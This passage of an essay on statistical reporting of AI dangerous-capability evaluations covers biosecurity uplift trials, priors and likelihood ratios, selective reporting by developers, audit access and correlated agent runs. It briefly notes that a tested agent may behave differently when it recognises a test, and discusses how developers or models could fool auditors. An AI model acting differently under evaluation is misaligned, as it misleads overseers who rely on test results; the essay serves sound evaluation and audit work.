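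Five successes provide little evidence. If each hypothesis uses the success rates that fit the data best, the likelihood ratio for a doubling over no effect is 2.3 to 1. Even for the best-fitting pair of rates, 16% and 4%, the ratio over a shared rate of 10% is only 2.9 to 1. A reader who started with even odds between that pair and the shared rate would end up giving the pair a probability of about 74%.

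The three statements are compatible, but readers would draw very different conclusions from them. A press officer could turn the first into "no risk" and the second into "90% certain to help bioterrorists". The likelihood ratio is harder to exaggerate, but only if readers know that 2.9 to 1 is weak evidence.

OpenAI and Marcus's larger disagreement was over how much uplift matters, and no reporting convention would have settled it. OpenAI called an uplift of 0.88 points mild, whereas Marcus called it a lot and argued that one malicious expert is enough. They were disputing the capability threshold, which OpenAI had left open.

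### The laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a real laboratory. In planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The actual rates were 6.6% in the internet-only group and 5.2% in the AI group. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with so few completions in the internet-only group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling.

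Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

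The trial's best-known results point in opposite directions. Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it (p = 0.759), but the Bayesian model estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" laboratory task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Those "typical" tasks include hypothetical ones that nobody attempted in the trial. For completing the core tasks themselves, the model's estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

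Most of the apparent disagreement between the two schools of statistics disappears when both analyse the same data. The table shows the results of applying the methods from the GPT-4 example to the main outcome alone.

| | GPT-4, formulation task | Active Site, core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with AI | 4 of 25 experts | 4 of 77 novices |
| Successes without AI | 1 of 25 experts | 5 of 76 novices |
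| One-sided exact p-value | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Probability that AI access helps, with uniform priors | 90% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio, doubling against no effect | 2.3 to 1 for a doubling | 2.6 to 1 for no effect |

A Bayesian who looked only at the core tasks would put the probability that AI helped at 36%, compared with 77.8% in Hong and colleagues' pooled model. The pooled model gives a higher probability because the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

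Success at cell culture may be weak evidence of being able to complete the whole sequence. In the chat records, Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, the task of assembling pieces of DNA. Cloning was also the only task where the AI group had the lower success rate. But that group got further through the steps of every task, and a separate Bayesian analysis of those steps gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped. A reader who cares about partial progress therefore has good grounds for the more worrying figure, while one who cares only about finished viruses has much less evidence either way.

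The priors are hard to judge from the paper. Hong and colleagues call them "weakly informative" in the methods section, meaning that they gently keep the estimates within a reasonable range, but don't give the distributions there, so readers have to look for them in the published code. Leaving them out falls short of what advocates of explicit priors ask for, because with only nine completions of the core sequence, even a prior that looks harmless could affect the estimates. The pooled estimates were at least broadly similar across the four models that the team fitted.

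Hong and colleagues caution that the low completion rates limit how informative the trial was. A co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), calls the result very informative because it surprised most experts and gave future trials a baseline for what novices can do. Both assessments are fair, given the likelihood ratios and the confidence interval discussed earlier. The main outcome is only weak evidence against a doubling (a likelihood ratio of 2.6 to 1 in favour of no effect) but strong evidence against a fivefold increase (about 39 to 1).

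Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a "positive trend" although the result was not statistically significant. It then says that the confidence intervals are wide and gives a "best estimate" of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range is the Bayesian model's credible interval for the core tasks. The confidence interval is considerably wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. A reader of the summary would reasonably assume that the narrower range came from the main comparison.

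### Sixty-five forecasters and one result

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's result. This is one of the few direct tests of how informed people react to an uplift result. The forecasters had already estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

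People can read the result correctly and still move in opposite directions. The trial also showed that a few novices can complete the core tasks with the internet alone. Someone who had expected almost all novices to fail would have learned that the work is easier than they thought, while the typical forecaster learned that it is harder. Anyone who thinks attackers are more likely to be trained biologists than novices can ignore the result without contradicting themselves. We can't tell from the counts alone how many of the 65 reasoned in these ways and how many made mistakes.

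This favours asking readers for their beliefs before the result comes out. If one panel member answered "0.2%" after the trial and another answered "2%", their earlier forecasts would show whether they disagreed about the evidence or had started far apart. The survey also asked how panel members would interpret possible future results. If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. Such answers show in advance how much a given result would matter to the people interpreting it.

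The forecasters' estimates were also closer together in the second survey. This is weaker evidence that the trial produced agreement, because by then they had seen one another's predictions, and people often move towards a group's view for reasons unrelated to the data.

### A large effect

Readers have much less room to disagree when the effect is large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 novices who worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the result is significant at any conventional level.

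A reader whose sceptical prior made them doubt any large effect would still end up believing in one after seeing the online study. In a review of medical trials, *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) used a strongly sceptical prior that puts 95% of its probability on ratios between 0.41 and 2.42. Applying that prior to the online study, with a bell-curve approximation for the logarithm of the odds ratio, lowers the estimate from 4.2 to about 3.0, with a credible interval from 2.0 to 4.6.

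The paper's abstract describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. This error could occur under any of the three conventions, and reporting both accuracy rates prevents it.

The remaining dispute is about relevance, because none of this was laboratory work and some participants only interpreted a paper the researchers gave them. A regulator could fully accept the effect and still doubt that it brings anyone much closer to a weapon.

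### The same trials under different conventions

Medical trials provide a larger sample of disagreements between conventions. Efthimiou and colleagues reanalysed 169 main outcomes from 130 trials that had found no significant effect. Using uninformative priors, they found that for 26 of these outcomes (15%), the treatment had a more than 90% probability of being better than the control. One of the trials compared a newer leukaemia drug with chemotherapy in children and young adults whose disease had returned, and found no statistically significant difference in disease-free survival. In the reanalysis, the drug had a 96% probability of being better and a 74% probability of reducing the hazard of relapse by at least a fifth.

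These numbers mostly express the evidence from the original analyses in another form. With an uninformative prior, the probability that a treatment does not help is almost the same as the one-sided p-value. A treatment with no effect would therefore show a probability of benefit above 90% in about 8% of its non-significant results. If none of the treatments worked, one would expect about 13 such cases among the 169, half the 26 that Efthimiou and colleagues found. Some of the 26 are probably real benefits, but a reader can't tell which from the probability alone.

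A significant effect may also be too small to matter. Efthimiou and colleagues counted a hazard reduction of at least 20% as clinically meaningful. For 25 of 234 significant outcomes from cancer trials, the probability that the treatment achieved this was below 50%. Doctors who read "significant" as "worthwhile" would have been too hopeful about those treatments. AI evaluators could instead be too alarmed by results from a very large benchmark, where a trivial gain in a dangerous skill would be significant.

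The choice of prior can matter more than the choice of convention. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes a study by Yarnell and colleagues, who reinterpreted 82 trials according to whether the treatment probably had an effect large enough to matter to patients. With sceptical priors, their verdict matched the original in 73 trials (89%), and seven of the 78 negative trials became positive. With an enthusiastic prior, 20 of the negative trials became positive, so the prior alone changed the verdict on at least 13 trials. An official who sees only "probably effective" cannot tell which kind of prior the analyst used.

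### How people read p-values and intervals

All this assumes that readers understand the reported result, but decades of surveys suggest that many do not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies from 1963 to 2024, with more than 15,000 participants. Most of the studies used questionnaires that asked students, researchers, doctors or statisticians what follows from a reported result. The review found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including people who teach statistics. Some questionnaire designers had marked a wrong answer as correct.

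One of the most common mistakes is to read a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The earlier example of 59 clean runs showed how badly this can mislead an official. This is an argument for explicit-prior reporting, which gives readers the kind of probability they already think they are getting.

People also mistake statistical significance for practical importance, and believe that a p-value shows how likely a repeat of the study is to give the same result. A fixed-threshold report can reduce the first error by stating the capability threshold in the same sentence as the verdict. For example, "The test did not rule out a success rate of 5%" is harder to misread than "no significant effect".

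Lytsy and colleagues found that reporting an estimate with a confidence interval instead of a p-value reduced some errors, though many people still made mistakes. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed students and researchers, giving them six false statements about a confidence interval. According to *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, both groups accepted three of the six on average, as many as they would have by guessing at random. Experience with statistics made no apparent difference.

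García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design could have produced the errors, and repeated the survey with two correct statements added to the list. Other critics suggested that people had read the statements in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data supports this, and that the alternative readings would not show where the true value lies.

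Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, published a dataset of psychologists' and students' answers to questions about p-values and confidence intervals. *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* reports that well over 90% of them misread at least one statement about p-values, and that a similar share misread at least one about confidence intervals. But the chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of statements, so these figures do not mean that over 90% would misunderstand any given report.

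People often treat a 95% confidence interval as if it had a 95% probability of containing the true value. For the invented agent with 50 failures, they would believe there is a 95% probability that its success rate is below 5.8%. With a uniform prior the correct figure is 5.7%, so the mistake hardly matters, but the figure rises to 6.5% under the worried prior, Beta(2, 20), and to about 10% under the more confident Beta(20, 200). The misreading is dangerous mainly when there is strong outside evidence that the agent is capable.

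There is less evidence on whether people understand Bayesian statements correctly. Efthimiou and colleagues cite research in which clinicians found probabilities and credible intervals more useful than p-values and confidence intervals after both were explained accurately, but this doesn't show that the clinicians understood them. A reader who correctly takes "93% probability" to be a probability may still overlook that it came from a uniform prior and would be 88% under a more worried evaluator's prior. The surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed covered p-values, significance and confidence intervals, so they can't show whether readers notice the prior.

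### Likelihood ratios and words for probability

Likelihood ratios are more work for readers, who have to combine them with a prior themselves. In 2013, the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues tested how people do this. They gave students and online volunteers a summary of a theft trial in which an expert stated the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or in words. Participants changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires. Some who read that the evidence gave weak support for guilt became less sure that the defendant was guilty, most often when the expert had used words.

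The invented developer's ratio of 8 to 1 would count as "weak support" on ENFSI's scale. An official who reacted as those participants did might read that the test weakly supports safety and become more worried, when the evidence should have reassured them. Martire and colleagues saw this reversal only with evidence of guilt, so it may not carry over to evidence of safety. Still, the experiments are a reason not to publish a likelihood ratio by itself. A table that converts several starting probabilities into final ones, like the earlier one for the 50 failures, spares readers the calculation without choosing a prior for them.

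Words that stand for probabilities cause similar trouble. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In a 24-country survey published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they thought sentences using these terms conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and this pattern held across 17 languages. When the sentences gave the numerical range next to the word, the answers moved closer to the official meanings.

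A developer that reports explicit priors and arrives at a posterior probability of 7% should print "7%" alongside any phrase such as "very unlikely", because many readers would take the phrase alone to mean a considerably higher probability. The same applies to OpenAI's "mild uplift" and to a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Readers can look up the IPCC's terms on its published scale, but they have to guess what these phrases mean.

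## Whether an outsider can audit the report

A regulator can understand every figure in a report and still be misled by what the developer left out. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 5%. The developer tests it five times, with 59 runs in each test and small changes to the instructions that don't affect its ability. There is about a 22% chance that at least one test produces no successes. If the developer reports only that test, the regulator sees "0 successes in 59 runs", which looks reassuring under all three conventions. The exact test gives a p-value of 4.8%, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, and the likelihood ratio for a rate of 1% over 5% is 11 to 1. All three calculations are correct, but they omit the other 236 runs.

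To catch this, an auditor needs the complete log of runs and a plan that the developer filed with someone else before the first run. Without the plan, the auditor can't tell from the log which choices the developer made after seeing the results.

### Choices that leave a trace

Each convention gives a developer different choices to bend. Some of them are visible in the finished report and others are not.

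| Choice | How a developer could bend it | What a reader of the report can see |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Presume that the agent is safe, then run a small test | The null, if the developer states it |
| Endpoint | Measure several outcomes and report the most favourable | Only the reported outcome |
| Correction for multiple tests | Apply a strict one when looking for uplift | The correction, and its effect if the raw p-values are there too |
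| Stopping point | Extend a disappointing test | The final number of runs, but not the planned number |
| Prior | Choose the one that passes, after the test | The chosen prior, but not the rejected ones |
| Model structure | Fit several models and report one | The chosen model, if the code is public |
| Pooling | Group a worrying task with many that the agent fails | The grouping, if there are results for each task |
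| The two rates in a likelihood ratio | Choose rates that are far apart | Both rates |

The first four rows belong to fixed-threshold reporting and the next three to explicit-prior reporting. A visible choice is less of a problem than a hidden one, because readers can often undo it. If a developer uses the Jeffreys prior and reports a 98% probability of safety after 50 failures, any reader can substitute the worried prior and get 88%, even if the developer tried three priors and picked the most flattering. Readers can't undo a hidden choice of endpoint, because the other outcomes are missing. This is a good argument for explicit priors, but it works best for simple statistical models.

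An outsider's ability to audit the report weakens quickly when the developer pools results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at one attack and in none of 90 attempts at nine others. With a uniform prior, the probability that the agent's success rate is below 5% is about 0.2% if the developer analyses the first attack alone, but about 75% if it treats all 100 attempts as one task. A reader can easily spot the problem from the counts for each attack, but not from the pooled count of 3 in 100. A hierarchical model with hundreds of tasks involves many more such choices, so an auditor needs the code and the results for every task.

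Choices made before any statistical analysis can also be hard to audit. In spring 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. It used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so the choice was not meant to mislead. But a reader could not have known that the format might hide a difference between the models.

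### What would have changed the conclusion

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard meant to make such choices visible. It was written for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, human baselines and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer can score well by describing a poor test clearly.

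The falsification criterion, the most demanding for our purposes, requires the developer to state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. For example, a developer who concludes that a model is below a capability threshold must name the combination of results that would have put it above. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it preregistered this interpretation by publishing it or giving it to a credible third party before the test. On a literal reading, a developer could still get full credit if it admitted that it had preregistered nothing. It may also change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

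McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer sends its conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. The developer will move the model to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, or raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Sending the conditions in advance would prevent the developer from changing them after seeing the results. But the conditions set capability thresholds without a significance level, so they don't specify how sure the developer must be that a score really exceeds the experts' average. A threshold can also be badly chosen even if it is preregistered. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. A fivefold improvement would have raised that to 33%, but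 this gain of 26 points would not have met the 30-point condition.

Reed and colleagues used the standard to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a criterion counts as met when any report met it for any benchmark, the three together met 16 of 23 at least in part, including eight in full. For its best-reported benchmark alone, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. No company said concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how the results would combine into a different verdict. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" but left them out of its report.

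All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time. The scores therefore don't show what companies do now or what less open companies did then. Reed and colleagues also concede that companies may have good reasons for weighing evidence as a whole instead of following a rule. Reed and colleagues propose that a company preregister a set of results that would *indicate* a higher risk, without committing to follow it. This seems a reasonable minimum, because a company that departs from its list has to explain why, and an auditor can judge the explanation.

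STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but its checklist has no item for two other things our auditor needs, the planned number of runs and the prior. Kaur's template, which has fields for the trial unit and the counts, would fill part of that gap. Neither STREAM nor the template includes much about the evaluators. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were selected and paid.

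### Looking at the results early

Checking the result after every run raises a test's error rate more than extending a disappointing test once does, because each check gives a dangerous agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer calculates the exact p-value after every run and stops as soon as it is 5% or less. The agent then passes if it has no successes by run 59, one by run 93, two by run 124, three by run 153 or four by run 181. An agent with a true success rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of meeting any single condition, but about a 12% chance of meeting at least one, and that chance rises further if the developer continues testing.

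The likelihood shows why the Bayesian stopping rule principle holds, so that extra looks leave the posterior unchanged. Suppose the developer reports one success in 93 runs. If the plan was always to do 93, the success could have come at any point, and the probability of the result is

93 × p × (1 − p)⁹²

If the plan was to stop after 59 clean runs, and to continue to 93 only after a single success, then that success must have come in the first 59 runs. The probability is

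59 × p × (1 − p)⁹²

The two formulas differ only in the number at the front, which doesn't depend on p and so cancels out of the posterior and any likelihood ratio. The p-value changes because it depends on results the developer could have got but didn't, and the stopping plan determines which results those are.

An auditor who checks a posterior doesn't need a record of when the developer planned to stop testing, but does need to know when the developer chose the prior. With no successes, the Jeffreys prior needs 20 fewer runs than the uniform prior to reach 95%, so a developer who keeps testing until some respectable prior gives the answer it wants regains much of the freedom that a fixed plan takes away. A regulator can prevent this by specifying the prior.

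E-values, such as the running ratio in Wald's sequential test, allow continuous checking and still guarantee an error rate. To see why, imagine a gambler who bets that the agent is safe, starting with $1 and staking everything on each run. Each run multiplies the money by the same factor as Wald's ratio. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

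The bet is fair, so no rule for when to stop can make it profitable on average. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, because with a higher chance, stopping at $20 would be profitable on average.

The regulator can therefore check the total after every run or add runs of its own. Because early checks are allowed, an agent that never succeeds needs 73 runs to pass, compared with 59 under a fixed plan.

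The developer must still fix the bet in advance. A gambler who bets on a success rate of 0% instead of 1% reaches $20 after only 59 runs without a success, but loses everything at the first success. If the developer can choose between the two bets after the test, the limit on the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. An e-value also can't protect against a developer who runs five tests and hides four, because the gambler's total is valid only if it includes every run.

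### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Even with complete logs and every plan on file, developers decide which agents to submit. They usually know more than the regulator about what an agent can do, from its training and from informal trials. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Stephen Bates and colleagues, 2022) analyses this situation. Its main example is a drug regulator (the "principal") and a company (the "agent", in the economist's sense) that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and wants to make money.

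Suppose that approval is worth G to the company, a trial costs C, and the test has significance level α. A company that knows its product is bad can still pass by luck, and its expected profit from trying is at most

α × G − C

Trying is worthwhile whenever this is positive, so the regulator can deter such companies only by setting α at or below C/G. A test strict enough for a less valuable product may therefore be too lenient for a more valuable one.

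Take an AI developer whose agent has a true success rate of exactly 5%, and who knows it. An official evaluation costs $2 million, mostly for preparation and delay, so extra runs add almost nothing. If release is worth $100 million and the regulator uses a 5% level, the developer expects to gain $5 million from a lucky pass and pay $2 million for the attempt. It should submit the agent. The regulator would have to set the level according to the developer's gains:

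| Value of release | Highest level that deters the developer | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 5% | 59 |
| $100 million | 2% | 77 |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 122 |

A strict test also blocks some safe agents. An agent with a true success rate of 1% has only a 29% chance of completing 122 runs without a success. The regulator could allow a few successes in a longer test, or it could keep the 5% level and make failure more expensive. With the 181-run test, which allows four successes, a total cost of $5 million would remove the dangerous developer's expected profit. A developer whose agent has a 1% success rate would pass about 96% of the time and could still expect to make about $91 million.

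The same arithmetic applies to repeated submissions. At a 5% level, a dangerous agent needs about 20 attempts on average to win a release worth $100 million, which costs $40 million at $2 million per attempt. The regulator could notice the repeated attempts from a log of all submissions, but not from a report on the last one.

Bates and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a reward scheme deters every company with a bad product if and only if the reward divided by the cost of the trial is an e-value. The developer with 50 clean runs has an e-value of 7.9, so the regulator could allow a limited release worth up to about $16 million, perhaps to a few vetted customers. A full release worth $100 million would need an e-value of 50, which takes 95 clean runs.

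This also makes it harder to use a prior based on past submissions. If half of all submitted agents are dangerous under a strict rule, more than half may be dangerous once the regulator relaxes it, because more developers will find it worth submitting a dangerous agent in the hope that it passes. The regulator would then need to revise the prior along with the rule.

In the model, developers know when an agent is dangerous and care only about money. In practice, many won't know, and those who do should find a lucky pass less attractive because they could be sued. The regulator also has to estimate the value of a release, which the developer has a reason to understate. Still, a leading AI model can be worth billions of dollars and an automated test may cost very little, so the usual 5% level is hard to defend when the developer is likely to know already whether the agent is dangerous.

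### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Using an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

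Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it submitted about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

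Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on commercial grounds and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because publishing them would then worsen the danger METR was investigating. But it comes from the company under assessment, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material it applies to.

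In its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) saw the redacted passages and attested that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers were in a worse position in November because METR wrote the redacted report itself, and no outside reviewer told them whether the redactions were fair.

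#### What each convention could repair

The published interval looks like something a fixed-threshold report would include, but it covers only the noise in the trend and leaves out the choices behind it. One choice was to include unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. Another was to use an index of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. A third was the comparison period, since METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR's overall judgement that the true figure could well be 1.3 or 3 accounts for more of the uncertainty from these choices than the interval does.

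A plan filed before 12 August could have fixed the index, the models and the date that separates the two periods. The date is especially easy to manipulate, because anyone who searches a series for the point after which growth looks fastest will find some acceleration by chance, for the same reason that checking a p-value repeatedly produces false passes. Nothing suggests that METR did this, but a dated plan would have let readers rule it out.

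A plan would also have had to name a capability threshold. If the threshold were double the earlier rate, it would fall within the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and a fixed-threshold test could not establish whether the acceleration had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra may well be right, but was judging the whole body of evidence, and a reader cannot reconstruct that judgement from the interval.

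Explicit priors could help an outsider more, because evaluators can use them to report the weight of secret evidence without revealing its content. METR's staff could have recorded their beliefs before the assessment, again after considering only the evidence they expected to publish, and a third time after considering everything. Suppose they gave a 20% probability to an acceleration of at least 1.5, then 60%, then 90%. The odds would have gone from 1 to 4, to 3 to 2, to 9 to 1, so the public evidence would have multiplied them by six, and the redacted evidence by six again.

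Readers could then apply the two factors to their own priors. Someone who started at 5% would reach about 24% on the public evidence alone, and about 65% if they also trusted METR's reading of the non-public evidence. The difference would show them how much of their conclusion depended on that trust. Publishing the factors would help competitors little, since METR was free to publish its overall conclusions anyway.

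Such figures would have been useful here because the result surprised METR, whose team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The team also disagreed internally, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, so separate figures from each member would be better than an average. These figures would still be opinions about evidence that nobody else could see. Infobae notes that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret that evidence.

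#### A second reader

Under either convention, readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion, so someone outside the developer has to read it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who must withhold details for safety reasons give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors publish a redacted version and send the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If a government institute had read all 100 pages, it could have told the public whether the redactions were fair and whether the evidence justified the 80% figure.

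METR's reviews show what such a reader can catch. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, with access to non-public information, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few participants. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader could not have discovered this by checking the statistics in the public version.

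A second reader would still depend on what the company provides. Anthropic supplied the data for the November assessment and withheld some items it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

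More testing can make up for limited access in some audits but not in others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could use. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals when auditors estimated how differently the model treats two groups of people. The researchers also simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting this. The audited models in both experiments were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a model like Claude.

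## What changes when the thing tested is a learned agent

The calculations so far treat every run as an independent draw with the same success rate. That assumption fits language-model agents less well than it fits dice. A single phrase in the instructions can make an agent fail the same way every time. The agent may do far better with other tools, or behave differently because it recognises a test, and its successor a few months later may be much more capable. All three conventions still work for such agents, but each needs more information than a count like "0 in 50" provides.

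### Runs that resemble one another

Suppose the invented developer wrote five versions of the instructions and ran the agent ten times with each. If one version confuses the agent, it will probably fail all ten of those runs, so the last nine add little. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is 0 if runs in a group are independent and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur shows that even a ρ of 0.1 substantially reduces it. The design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample. In groups of ten, the developer's 50 runs would be equivalent to about 26 independent runs.

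Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact test, because it is an approximation and seldom a whole number. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own success rate, is more accurate. For the 50 failures it gives these results:

| | 50 independent runs | Five groups of ten, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact p-value for a rate of 5% | 7.7% | 17% |
| Probability that the average rate is below 5%, uniform prior | 93% | 84% |
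| Likelihood ratio for 1% over 5% | 8 | 4 |

The correlation weakens the evidence under every convention. To pass at the 5% level, the developer would now need 90 clean runs (nine groups of ten) instead of 59.

Estimating ρ is harder. Fifty failures look the same whether the runs were independent or nearly identical, so ρ can't be estimated from them. An evaluator who uses fixed thresholds has to set an upper limit on ρ before the test. The most cautious limit, 1, reduces the 50 runs to five, and an agent with a 5% success rate would then produce no successes 77% of the time. With an explicit prior, the evaluator can instead base a distribution for ρ on easier tasks where similar agents sometimes succeeded, which is an advantage if those tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

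The correlation can be far above 0.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rates on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the correlation would be about 0.78. METR runs each task six times, and those six runs would then provide about as much evidence about other tasks of that length as 1.2 independent runs. To generalise to other tasks, an evaluator should therefore add tasks before adding runs.

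An average success rate also doesn't show how much a persistent attacker could gain. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time at every attack has a 45% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. Another agent might succeed every time at one of 100 attacks and never at the other 99. Its average is also 1%, but an attacker who knows which attack works needs only one attempt.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate how success rates vary across tasks by fitting a mixture of beta distributions to a few attempts at each task. For each of 104 combinations of model and benchmark, they used five attempts per task to predict performance over 60 attempts. Their average errors were 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points when they used each task's observed rate. The method assumes that attempts at the same task are independent once its success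 rate is known, and the benchmarks covered only mathematics and science questions.

### What counts as one trial

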